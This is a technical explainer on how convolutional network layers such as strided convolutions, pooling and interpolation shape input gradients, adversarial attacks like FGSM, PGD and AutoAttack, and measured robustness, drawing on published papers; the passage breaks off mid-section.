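# How architecture shapes adversarial gradients and robustness in convolutional networks

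## What is an adversarial gradient, and how is it used to measure robustness?

An adversarial example is an image that somebody has changed slightly to make a model misclassify it. The change, called an adversarial perturbation, can be too faint for a person to notice. To construct one, an attacker usually computes the input gradient, which is the derivative of the loss (a number that expresses how wrong the model's answer is) with respect to each colour value in the image. The attacker then raises or lowers each value slightly, in whichever direction the gradient indicates will increase the loss. An input gradient used in this way is called an adversarial gradient.

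Researchers measure robustness by using the gradient to attack a model on a set of test images and counting how many it still classifies correctly. That count depends both on the model and on how well the gradient indicates which pixel changes will fool the model. Because the gradient is computed backwards through every layer of the network, the design of the layers can change the count without changing how easy the model is to fool.

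### What a convolutional network computes

A convolution slides a small grid of weights, often 3×3, across its input. At each position, it outputs the weighted sum of the values underneath. A layer has many of these grids, called filters, and each produces its own output grid, called a feature map. The network applies a simple nonlinear function between convolutions, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A classifier's final layer outputs one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class.

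The ResNet classifiers that He, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) reduce an image's resolution in steps. A 7×7 convolution with stride 2, meaning that the filter moves two positions at a time, reduces a 224×224 image to 112×112. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each 3×3 window, reduces it to 56×56. Three later stages each begin by halving the resolution again, to 28×28, 14×14 and 7×7, and the network then averages each feature map into a single number. ResNets also have skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. Where a block reduces the resolution, its skip connection must do the same. In the version that *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) describes, the skip connection uses a 1×1 convolution with stride 2, which reads only one position in four.

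Segmentation networks assign a class to every pixel, so they have to restore the resolution lost in downsampling. *U-Net* (Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox, 2015) introduced the standard encoder-decoder design. The encoder alternates 3×3 convolutions with 2×2 max pooling. At each step, the decoder raises the resolution and concatenates the encoder's feature map from the same level, which still holds the fine detail. The loss sums a cross-entropy term for each pixel.

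Two common ways to raise resolution are bilinear interpolation and transposed convolution. Bilinear interpolation computes each new value as a fixed weighted average of its four nearest neighbours. A transposed convolution inserts zeros between the old values and then applies a learned filter. *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2014) calls this operation backwards strided convolution, because it swaps the forward and backward passes of an ordinary strided convolution. Backpropagating a gradient through a strided convolution therefore applies a transposed convolution to it.

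### Frequencies, sampling and aliasing

Dropping positions has a cost that is easiest to see in terms of waves. Any image, feature map or gradient is a sum of waves of different frequencies. Slow waves carry broad changes in brightness, and fast ones carry edges and fine texture. The Fourier transform computes how much of each wave is present. For a grid of $H$ rows and $W$ columns that holds the value $a_{r,c}$ in row $r$ and column $c$ (counting from zero),

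$$A_{u,v}=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{r,c} a_{r,c}\,\exp\!\big(-2\pi j\,(ur/H+vc/W)\big),$$

where $j$ is the imaginary unit and $u$ and $v$ count cycles down and across the grid. The sizes of these numbers form the spectrum.

The sampling theorem sets a limit on what a grid can hold: the sampling rate must be more than twice the highest frequency present. Half the sampling rate is the Nyquist limit. A wave above it does not disappear when a layer samples too coarsely. It turns up as a slower wave that was never there, and this is aliasing. Take a row of eight pixels and two patterns, a cosine that completes one cycle across the row and another that completes three:

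| Pixel | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cycle | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Three cycles | 1 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | −1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 |

Keeping only every second pixel (0, 2, 4 and 6) turns both rows into 1, 0, −1, 0. Four samples across the row can only represent waves of fewer than two cycles, so the three-cycle pattern becomes identical to the one-cycle pattern, and no later layer can distinguish them.

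A stride-2 convolution is equivalent to an ordinary convolution followed by discarding every second point in each direction (Grabinski, Jung and colleagues, 2022, *FrequencyLowCut Pooling*). Filtering out the high frequencies first would prevent the aliasing this can cause, but common networks have no step that guarantees such filtering. Grabinski and colleagues suspect that aliasing may cause a network to respond to small local perturbations as if they were changes to the whole image.

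### How much damage a small perturbation can do

The loss $L(\theta,x,y)$ depends on the network's weights $\theta$, the image $x$ and its correct label $y$. The input gradient is $g=\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)$. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients in training, computes $g$ in one forward and one backward pass, but here the weights stay fixed and the pixels are the variables.

For a small perturbation $\delta$, the loss changes by approximately $g\cdot\delta=\sum_i g_i\delta_i$. How large can the attacker make this sum? That depends on the budget $\varepsilon$, the largest perturbation allowed. Under an L∞ budget no pixel value may move by more than $\varepsilon$, so each term is at most $\varepsilon|g_i|$, and

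$$g\cdot\delta\;\le\;\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|=\varepsilon\|g\|_1 .$$

The attacker reaches the limit by setting each $\delta_i$ to $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ to match the sign of $g_i$. Under an L2 budget, the Euclidean length of the perturbation may not exceed $\varepsilon$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives $g\cdot\delta\le\varepsilon\|g\|_2$, and the best perturbation points in the direction of the gradient.

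Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, derive both cases from one rule about pairs of norms. They note that the estimate is exact only for infinitely small perturbations. For real ones, the curvature of the loss could in principle matter more, but in their experiments the first-order term dominated.

Tiny changes add up because an image contains so many values: 150,528 for a 224×224 colour image. Suppose the gradient at each value has a size of only 0.0001, and the budget is 4/255, or four brightness levels out of 255. Moving every value by the full budget in the direction of its gradient's sign raises the loss by about 0.24. If the signs are random instead, a perturbation of the same size typically changes the loss by only about 0.0006, nearly 400 times less, because the contributions mostly cancel.

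### FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes the best L∞ step from that calculation and stops there:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)).$$

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), arguing that networks behave nearly linearly over short distances. For logistic regression, which is a linear classifier, the FGSM step is exact. Their logistic model for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean images and 99% after an FGSM step with $\varepsilon=0.25$, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

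The sign function discards the size of each gradient entry. A pixel with a gradient of one billionth therefore changes as much as a pixel with a gradient of one, but a pixel with a gradient of exactly zero does not change.

On a deep network one big step can overshoot, because the gradient at the original image may be out of date by the time the pixels have moved. FGSM, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses, is a design for speed and not for the best possible perturbation. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient at each:

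$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\right).$$

The projection $\Pi$ returns the image to the allowed region. For an L∞ budget, it clips each pixel value to within $\varepsilon$ of the original and to the valid brightness range. For an L2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself instead of its sign. Attackers commonly run PGD from several random starting points inside the budget and keep the result that is worst for the network. Grabinski and colleagues, for example, use 50 steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255, with 10 random restarts.

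Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations but with very similar losses. From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. The conjecture was reasonable given the evidence, but later work found many models on which ordinary PGD is a weak attack.

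### Robust accuracy and how researchers estimate it

Ideally, robust accuracy would be the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) notes that computing this exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Papers instead report the share of images still classified correctly under a stated attack and budget.

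Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. If an attack finds perturbations that fool the network on 400 of 1,000 images, true robust accuracy on that set is at most 60%. It could be lower, since the attack may have missed successful perturbations for the other 600. A weaker attack gives a looser bound. Certified methods give a lower bound by proving that no perturbation within the budget changes the network's answer. True robust accuracy lies between the two bounds, which are often far apart.

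Adversarial training is the main way to raise it. Mądry and colleagues write it as a problem with two levels,

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right],$$

where $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations. In practice the inner maximum means running FGSM or PGD on each batch of training images against the current weights, and the outer minimum means training on the results. Grabinski and colleagues put the usual cost at seven to fifteen times that of ordinary training.

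To make reported figures comparable, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, assembled AutoAttack, which needs no tuning by the user. It consists of four attacks:

- APGD on the cross-entropy loss, a version of PGD that chooses its own step size. It begins with steps of $2\varepsilon$ and checks at intervals whether at least three quarters of recent steps raised the loss. If they did not, or if progress has stalled, it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far.
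- APGD on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), aimed in turn at nine wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, again with nine target classes.
- Square Attack, a random search that makes up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradient.

Each attack runs on the images that survived the ones before it, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail.

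The change of loss matters because the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks towards zero when a network assigns nearly all its probability to the correct class, and the computer may round it to exactly zero. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant has this effect without changing any predictions. DLR divides one difference between logits by another, so the constant cancels. For one defended network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Croce and Hein measured 89.48% robust accuracy with APGD on cross-entropy and 0% with APGD on DLR.

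For 48 of 49 published deterministic models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper, and for 13 the drop exceeded ten percentage points. Croce and Hein still present it as a minimum test rather than a definitive one.

RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues built on AutoAttack, sets the L∞ budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the leaderboard's 186 adversarially trained models. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack. The most robust ImageNet model classifies 78.80% of clean images correctly and 62.12% under AutoAttack. Both are very large networks. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a small ResNet-18 reaches about 50% robust accuracy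 on CIFAR-10 with a form of adversarial training that takes little compute. On clean CIFAR-10 images, Bunzel found that adversarially trained models are on average 7.6 points less accurate than undefended networks of the same or a similar architecture.

### When the gradient is a poor guide

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients fail to guide the attack even though successful perturbations exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) developed or adapted the usual remedies in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs a troublesome layer normally on the forward pass and replaces it with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. If the layer's output closely resembles its input, as with a denoising filter, the backward pass can simply skip the layer. Expectation over transformation (EOT) handles randomized models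 by averaging the gradient over many random draws before each step.

BPDA and EOT are often used in adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular model or defence. Other attacks avoid using the target model's gradient. Square Attack sends queries to the model and uses the scores it returns. A transfer attack builds the perturbation on a different network, called the surrogate, and then tries it on the target.

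Athalye and colleagues note that one successful attack is enough to refute a defence, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. A good score under a standard attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness by itself. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024) reports a CIFAR-10 ensemble that kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 18.2% under an adaptive attack. When a change of architecture raises measured robustness, the reason may be that few successful perturbations exist within the budget, or that the attack misses them because the model's gradient is hard to use.

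## What happens to a gradient on its way back through a resizing, pooling or strided layer?

An input gradient is computed backward from the loss to the pixels, one layer at a time. Most layers of a convolutional network preserve resolution, but those that change it (strided convolutions, pooling, interpolation) can leave gaps and grid patterns in the gradient.

### Why downsampling an image upsamples its gradient

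Take a layer whose outputs are fixed weighted sums of its inputs, $y=Rx$. The entry $R_{ij}$ is the weight of input $j$ in output $i$. Let $h_i=\partial L/\partial y_i$ be the gradient that arrives from the later layers. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j}=\sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i}\,\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j}=\sum_i R_{ij}\,h_i ,\qquad\text{so}\qquad g=R^{\top}h .$$

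The forward pass works along the rows of $R$, each of which lists the inputs that one output combines. The backward pass uses the same weights but works down the columns, each of which lists the outputs to which one input contributes. If $R$ turns eight values into four, its transpose turns four into eight, so a layer that shrinks the image enlarges the gradient, and vice versa. The sizes must change this way because the gradient at any point in the network has the same shape as the data there, as Boué (2018) points out in *Deep learning for pedestrians*.

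A convolution can be written as a matrix multiplication once the image is flattened into a single column of numbers. In an example from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a 2×2 kernel turns a 3×3 input into a 2×2 output, so the matrix has four rows and nine columns, mostly zeros. Backpropagation multiplies the output gradient by the transpose of this matrix. Software usually implements a transposed convolution as this backward pass, according to *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016).

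The simplest downsampling layer keeps every second value and drops the rest. For four inputs,

$$R=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&0&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad R^{\top}\begin{pmatrix}h_0\\h_1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}h_0\\0\\h_1\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The zeros are correct. Changing a value that the layer drops does not change the loss, and the gradient records exactly that.

They also produce the high frequencies. In the earlier example, two cosines on eight pixels, one with one cycle and one with three, both became 1, 0, −1, 0 after the layer dropped every second pixel. If the gradient that comes back to this layer is also 1, 0, −1, 0, the transpose returns 1, 0, 0, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0, which is the average of the two cosines. Aliasing in the forward pass makes the network respond to the fast wave as strongly as to the slow one, so the gradient contains both in equal amounts and an attacker can use either.

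### Strided convolutions

A 3-wide convolution of stride 2 computes output $i$ from pixels $2i-1$, $2i$ and $2i+1$, with weights $a$, $b$ and $c$. Pixel $2i$ contributes to one output only and receives the gradient $b\,h_i$. Pixel $2i+1$ contributes to two outputs and receives $c\,h_i+a\,h_{i+1}$. With all weights and all incoming gradients equal to 1, the gradient along the row is 1, 2, 1, 2. In two dimensions the counts multiply:

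$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2&1&2\\2&4&2&4\\1&2&1&2\\2&4&2&4\end{pmatrix}$$

In the worst case for a 3×3 kernel with stride 2, where all the weights are equal, one pixel in four gets four times the gradient of its diagonal neighbour because of how the windows overlap, not because of the image. If the weights are random and independent, as they are before training, the contributions partly cancel, and the typical gradient sizes for pixels covered by one, two and four windows are in the ratio 1 : 1.4 : 2.

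Stacking such layers adds coarser grids to the fine one. Two in a row, with all weights equal to 1, turn a constant gradient into the repeating pattern 1, 3, 2, 3, so in two dimensions the entries range from 1 to 9. Wider kernels spread the gradient more evenly. The 7×7 convolution at the entrance of a ResNet, also with stride 2, covers pixels alternately 3 and 4 times along a row, or 9, 12 or 16 times in two dimensions. This layer comes last in the backward pass and blurs some of the grid pattern left by the later layers.

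The stride-2 1×1 convolution on a ResNet's skip connections is the extreme case, because it returns a gradient of exactly zero to three pixels in four. *How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) notes that ResNet34 and ResNet50 both contain such layers. Those pixels usually still receive a gradient from the block's other branch, since backpropagation adds the gradients from the two branches. In a ResNet34 block, the other branch starts with a stride-2 3×3 convolution. With the usual padding, this convolution covers only one of every four pixels just once, and that is the pixel the skip connection uses.

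These patterns can matter to anyone who optimises an image by gradient. Herdt and colleagues reconstructed animal photographs from the values inside a ResNet50, either by gradient descent on the pixels or with an image generator. They then ran the reconstructions through a second network and measured how closely its internal values matched those for the original photograph. For reconstructions from the first stage of the ResNet50, plain gradient descent scored 0.974 and the generator 0.954 when the second network was a ResNet34. When it was a VGG19, which downsamples by max pooling, gradient descent fell to 0.722, while the generator fell less, to 0.801. Herdt and colleagues attribute gradient descent's high score with the ResNet34 to the strided convolutions that both ResNets use. That is plausible, but VGG19 also differs from a ResNet in many other ways.

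A strided layer can produce an uneven gradient even when every pixel contributes to the same number of outputs. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 2×2 kernel with stride 2 and weights 1, 1, 1 and −1, where each pixel contributes to exactly one output. The gradient of the summed output is +1 at three pixels in each 2×2 block and −1 at the fourth, and this pattern repeats across the whole image.

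Whether the grid appears depends on how the kernel's weights add up. In the 3-wide case, a constant incoming gradient returns $b$ to the even pixels and $a+c$ to the odd ones, so the grid vanishes when $b=a+c$. The weights 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 satisfy this, but three equal weights do not. *Fixed Smooth Convolutional Layer for Avoiding Checkerboard Artifacts in CNNs* (Kinoshita and Kiya, 2020) gives the general condition that the kernel must be the convolution of some other kernel with a flat block of equal weights as wide as the stride. Training could in principle find such kernels, but nothing in the loss favors them.

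### Resizing by interpolation

Bilinear interpolation has no learned weights, so the gaps and grids it causes depend only on the geometry. The usual half-pixel convention treats pixels as small squares. When the layer shrinks an image by a factor $s$, the centre of output pixel $i$ lies at position $s(i+\tfrac12)-\tfrac12$ in the source. For $s=4$ this is $4i+1.5$, halfway between pixels $4i+1$ and $4i+2$, so the output is the mean of those two, and pixels $4i$ and $4i+3$ have no influence. In two dimensions, each output uses 4 pixels from a block of 16. Each of those four receives a quarter of the output's gradient, and the other twelve receive zero.

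Odd factors are worse, because the output then falls exactly on a source pixel and the other three weights are zero.

| Shrinking factor | Source pixels used per block | Share of pixels with a gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 of 4 | 100% |
| 3 | 1 of 9 | 11% |
| 4 | 4 of 16 | 25% |
| 5 | 1 of 25 | 4% |
| 8 | 4 of 64 | 6% |

*Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) describes how bilinear resizing, a common default in image libraries, computes each output pixel from only four source pixels, however large the source image is. An attacker can write a second picture into those pixels, and it appears when software shrinks the image. This is called an image-scaling attack, and it requires knowing only the scaling method and the target size. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) adds that OpenCV and TensorFlow, two widely used libraries, in effect copy single pixels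 when the scaling factor is an odd integer. A gradient attack that includes the resizing step changes the same pixels that an image-scaling attack does, because only they have a gradient.

Antialiasing widens the interpolation filter in proportion to the shrinking factor $s$, so that no pixel is left without a gradient. For $s=4$, each output draws on eight pixels along a row, and a constant incoming gradient returns 1/4 of its value to every pixel in the row.

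Enlarging has the opposite effect on the gradient. When bilinear interpolation doubles the length of a row, source pixel $i$ contributes to four outputs, and its gradient is

$$g_i=\tfrac14 h_{2i-1}+\tfrac34 h_{2i}+\tfrac34 h_{2i+1}+\tfrac14 h_{2i+2}.$$

This blurs the gradient and then keeps every second value. If the incoming gradient alternates between +1 and −1, the fastest pattern the row can hold, the four terms cancel and the result is zero. A transposed convolution doesn't guarantee this cancellation, because its backward pass is an ordinary strided convolution with learned weights. It can alias the gradient just as a strided convolution aliases an image.

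In a segmentation network such as U-Net, the gradient first passes back through the decoder, where the upsampling layers reduce its resolution. It then passes back through the encoder, where the pooling and strided layers increase its resolution and can add grid patterns. The gradient at the input pixels may therefore be uneven even if the decoder is smooth.

### Max pooling

Average pooling divides the gradient equally among the pixels of a window. Max pooling sends all of it to the pixel with the largest value. When windows overlap, as the 3×3 windows of stride 2 in a ResNet do, one pixel can have the largest value in several of them, and its gradients add up (*ONNXExplainer*, 2023). A pixel where four windows overlap can receive four times the gradient of a single window while all its neighbours receive none.

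The position of the largest value in each max-pooling window depends on the image, so the non-zero gradients form an irregular scatter rather than a fixed grid. Their positions also shift during an attack. Suppose a 2×2 window holds the values 7, 6, 5 and 3, the loss rises when the pooled value falls, and the budget allows each value to change by up to 2. Only the 7 has a non-zero gradient. FGSM lowers it to 5, which leaves the 6 as the largest value, so the pooled value drops by 1 instead of the 2 predicted from the gradient. Lowering both the 7 and the 6 would achieve the full drop, but FGSM leaves the 6 unchanged because its gradient at the original image is zero. PGD with steps of 1 achieves the full drop in three steps because it recomputes the gradient at each step.

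A linear resizing layer passes gradients back through its transpose, which is exact for perturbations of any size as far as that layer is concerned. A pixel with four times the gradient has four times the influence on the layer's outputs, so a regular grid in the gradient is not a sign of gradient masking. Max pooling, by contrast, makes the gradient a somewhat worse guide over larger steps, which is a reason to use PGD rather than FGSM against networks that contain it.

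### Averaging and skipping compared

The transpose rule lets us calculate directly whether it matters to an attacker if a layer shrinks the image by averaging or by skipping pixels. Suppose the layer shrinks each side by a factor $s$, and the same gradient $h$ arrives from the later layers in both cases.

| | Skipping | Averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels with a gradient, per block of $s^2$ | 1 | $s^2$ |
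| Gradient at each of them | $h_i$ | $h_i/s^2$ |
| L1 norm of the whole gradient | $\lVert h\rVert_1$ | $\lVert h\rVert_1$ |
| L2 norm of the whole gradient | $\lVert h\rVert_2$ | $\lVert h\rVert_2/s$ |

To first order, an L∞ attack of size $\varepsilon$ can raise the loss by $\varepsilon$ times the gradient's L1 norm, which is the same whether the layer averages each $s \times s$ block or keeps one pixel and skips the rest. The attack has to change every pixel under averaging and only one in $s^2$ under skipping, but an L∞ limit doesn't restrict how many pixels change. An L2 attack can raise the loss by about $\varepsilon$ times the L2 norm, which is $s$ times smaller under averaging, so the attack must be $s$ times larger to have the same effect. Max pooling without overlap behaves like skipping here, at least until a different pixel becomes the maximum in a block.

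This calculation, made for this comparison, covers a single layer next to the pixels. Nobody measured it on a trained network. The result changes deeper in a network. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that in networks with random weights, each average pooling over $a$ values divides every entry of the input gradient by about $\sqrt a$. With $a=s^2$, this is the same factor $s$ as before, but the L1 norm falls too.

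The two results are compatible. In a deep network, the gradient also passes back through earlier convolutions, and random convolutions spread a sparse gradient over many pixels while roughly keeping its L2 norm. Once both gradients are equally spread out, the one with the smaller L2 norm also has the smaller L1 norm. Skipping then no longer benefits from concentrating the gradient on a few pixels, and average pooling helps against both kinds of attack.

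Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested this on trained networks. They built CNNs with six convolutional blocks for CIFAR-10, put a 2×2 downsampling layer after every second block, and trained 20 networks for each of three downsampling methods (average pooling, max pooling and striding). Clean accuracy was nearly the same for all three. The networks with average pooling were more robust to attack than the others, but by less than the theorem predicts. Their gradients had grown about tenfold during training. Training can evidently undo much of the pooling layer's effect by increasing the weights elsewhere.

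"Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts" (2016), which traced the checkerboards in computer-generated images to transposed convolution, noted that strided convolutions can put the same pattern into gradients. It suggested, without investigating the idea, that this might exaggerate adversarial examples, because small changes to a few favoured pixels could have outsized effects. The arithmetic supports this for L2 attacks, though the effect can be small. The grid of 1, 2, 2 and 4 has an L2 norm of 5 per block, against 4.5 if the same total were evenly spread, so the attacker gains 11%. Putting the whole gradient on one pixel in four would double the norm. For L∞ attacks, concentrating the gradient doesn't help the attacker, because only the total matters.

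### What the sign step does to gaps and grids

FGSM and L∞ PGD use only the sign of each gradient entry, so patterns that differ only in magnitude don't appear in the perturbation. A grid of 1, 2, 2 and 4 disappears because all four entries are positive, so every pixel moves by $+\varepsilon$. The grid in the example from *Smooth Deep Saliency* remains because every fourth entry has the opposite sign.

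Gaps in the gradient survive the sign step only where the gradient is exactly zero. In a ResNet, the other branch fills the gaps left by the skip connection, so near-zero entries are more likely than exact zeros. The sign step turns these entries into full-sized changes that barely raise the loss. With PGD from a random starting point, a pixel whose gradient is exactly zero at every step keeps its random starting value.

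An L2 attack follows the gradient itself, so it preserves all of these patterns. With the 1, 2, 2, 4 grid, the pixel that the kernel covers four times accounts for 64% of the perturbation's squared length.

### How strong the effect is in real networks

In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) measured the high frequencies in the gradients of real classifiers. They were studying how to explain a network's answers with saliency maps, which are noisy-looking pictures of the gradient that indicate which pixels led to the answer. At each layer, they computed the gradient's spectrum, averaged it over all directions, and fitted a straight line to strength against frequency. A steep downward slope means the gradient is smooth, and a slope near zero means it has a lot of high-frequency content.

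In ResNet50, the slope jumped towards zero at each downsampling step on the way back and barely changed in between. An untrained ResNet50 gave almost the same curve, so the jumps come from the architecture rather than training. When Muzellec and colleagues replaced both the max pooling and the strided convolutions with average pooling, the gradients became much smoother, although some high frequencies remained. Because they changed both, this comparison does not isolate the effect of max pooling.

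Muzellec and colleagues' tests on VGG16 are easier to interpret because that network downsamples only by max pooling. The same jumps appeared, and switching to average pooling removed them. They also varied the stride of the pooling layers. A stride of 1, which leaves the resolution unchanged, added less high-frequency content than a stride of 2, but going from 2 to 4 made little further difference. The effect therefore comes partly from keeping only the largest value in each window and partly from skipping positions.

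Muzellec and colleagues tested whether these high frequencies contain anything useful by using the gradient to predict how the network's output changes when the image changes slightly. They started with the full gradient and removed more and more of its high frequencies, down to a cutoff of 5 on a scale where 224 means no filtering. Even at that cutoff, the prediction error stayed close to that of the full gradient. A gradient of zeros, a shuffled gradient and random noise all did worse. For ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, and ViT, a transformer, the zero and shuffled gradients gave errors about ten times those of the most heavily filtered gradient. Muzellec and colleagues conclude that the high frequencies are uninformative and can count as noise.

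That may be right for saliency maps, but it does not follow for attacks, and they ran none. An attacker builds the perturbation from the gradient, so every frequency component of the gradient adds to the loss. If an L2 attacker removes the high frequencies and rescales the rest to the full budget, the first-order gain falls from $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_2$ to $\varepsilon\lVert g_{\text{low}}\rVert_2$, where $g$ is the gradient and $g_{\text{low}}$ is the part that remains. If the high frequencies made up half of the gradient's squared length, the attacker would lose 29% of the gain, even if the remaining part still predicted ordinary changes well.

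In this literature, "high frequency" can also describe an output that oscillates rapidly as the value of one pixel changes. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, prove that taking a derivative always amplifies high frequencies of this kind, whatever the architecture. For example, if $x$ is the pixel's value, the derivative of $\sin(\omega x)$ is $\omega\cos(\omega x)$, whose amplitude grows with $\omega$. These frequencies make a gradient unstable from one image to the next, but they do not by themselves produce a grid across the image.

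### Smoothing the gradient

There are several ways to take the grids out, and they differ in whether they change the network or only its gradient.

Kinoshita and Kiya insert a fixed averaging kernel, as wide as the stride, before each strided convolution and then train the network as usual. The kernel makes the layer satisfy their condition regardless of the learned weights, and the checkerboard in the backward pass disappears. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 81.2% to 86.2% for a ResNet-18 and from 85.2% to 86.3% for a ResNet-101. They credit the cleaner gradients, but the kernel also blurs the features in the forward pass. This blurring could have helped by itself, because the networks were trained without data augmentation and had fitted their training images almost perfectly. They didn't test any attacks. Alias-free pooling also blurs before downsampling, and other researchers have tested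 it under attack.

In *Smooth Deep Saliency*, Herdt and colleagues start from networks that are already trained, and compare three methods:

- A backward hook changes only the gradient. At each strided convolution it averages four copies of the gradient, shifted by zero or one pixel in each direction.
- A forward hook runs each strided convolution on four shifted copies of its input and averages the results.
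- A bilinear surrogate replaces each strided convolution with two ordinary 3×3 convolutions and a bilinear shrinking step between them, which Herdt and colleagues train to reproduce the original layer's output.

Because convolution is linear, the forward hook is equivalent to Kinoshita and Kiya's averaging kernel without the retraining, and the backward hook applies the same kernel to the gradient alone. Without that retraining, ResNet34's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 73.29% to 53.25% with the forward hook, evidently because the network had come to depend on detail that the averaging removes. ResNet50 lost only about three points. The surrogates kept nearly all the accuracy, with ResNet34 at 73.12% instead of 73.29% and ResNet50 at 76.05% instead of 76.15%.

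Herdt and colleagues measured roughness by total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring values. Averaged over four classifiers, total variation fell by 12.6% with the surrogate, 19.5% with the backward hook and 21.8% with the forward hook. These figures are for gradients at hidden layers, and all three methods leave the first downsampling layer unchanged. In the ResNet34 examples without correction, the maps showed strong checkerboards at hidden layers but were smooth at the input, so a grid deep in the network does not necessarily reach the pixels at full strength.

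One result from Herdt and colleagues suggests that the grid partly reflects how the network works. The deletion test removes parts of the image in the order of importance a map assigns them, and a good map makes the network's confidence fall quickly. On this test, the surrogate's maps were about 12% worse than those from the original ImageNet networks. They propose that strided convolutions make some pixels count for more than others, so the original network relies on fewer of them. If so, a smoothed gradient looks better but describes the network less accurately.

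Muzellec and colleagues filter the finished gradient without changing the network or its backward pass. Their method, FORGrad, removes all frequencies above a cutoff, which they choose for each architecture and type of saliency map. They score maps by faithfulness, which combines the deletion test with its reverse, adding pixels to an empty image. On ResNet50, filtering raised the score from 0.18 to 0.28 for a plain gradient map and from 0.23 to 0.37 for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. Two other methods that already scored 0.36 did not improve. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) criticizes FORGrad for using the same cutoff on every image and for only suppressing high frequencies, never restoring anything. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) still includes the method in its comparisons. Muzellec and colleagues suggest that filtering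 gradients during training might also make networks more robust, but they did not try it.

Max pooling normally passes gradient back only to the largest value in each window, and ReLU blocks it for units below zero. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) softens both rules by letting some gradient through to pixels just below the maximum and to units slightly below zero, without changing the forward pass. The resulting gradient maps scored better than ordinary gradients in 46 of 60 comparisons across two convolutional networks and one transformer.

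They also changed images step by step along the softened gradient. After ten steps, photographs without an ostrich showed recognisable necks, eyes and beaks, whereas ordinary gradients had given mostly noise that looked like an adversarial perturbation. The steps were large and the changes plainly visible, so this was not an attack within a small perturbation budget. Softening the gradient is not a defence either, because the classifier gives the same answer to every image as before. An attacker can also use a softened backward pass, much as BPDA replaces a layer that is hard to differentiate with a smooth approximation.

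## Does a network's architecture leave a pattern in the attacks made on it?

Layers that change resolution can leave grid patterns in an input gradient. An attack then combines many such gradients, often keeps only their signs, and clips the result, so the grid may not survive in the finished perturbation. *From a Fourier-Domain Perspective on Adversarial Examples to a Wiener Filter Defense* (Kapoor, Bär and colleagues, 2020) examined finished attacks on two segmentation networks and found that regular patterns did survive and differed between the networks.

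### Grids and boxes

The images came from Cityscapes, a collection of 5,000 photographs of German streets, each 2,048 by 1,024 pixels. One network, ICNet, is a fast design that processes each image at three resolutions in separate streams and then merges them. It resizes its data by bilinear interpolation at six points. The other network, FCN, is a VGG16 classifier converted for segmentation. It downsamples by max pooling and restores the resolution with transposed convolutions.

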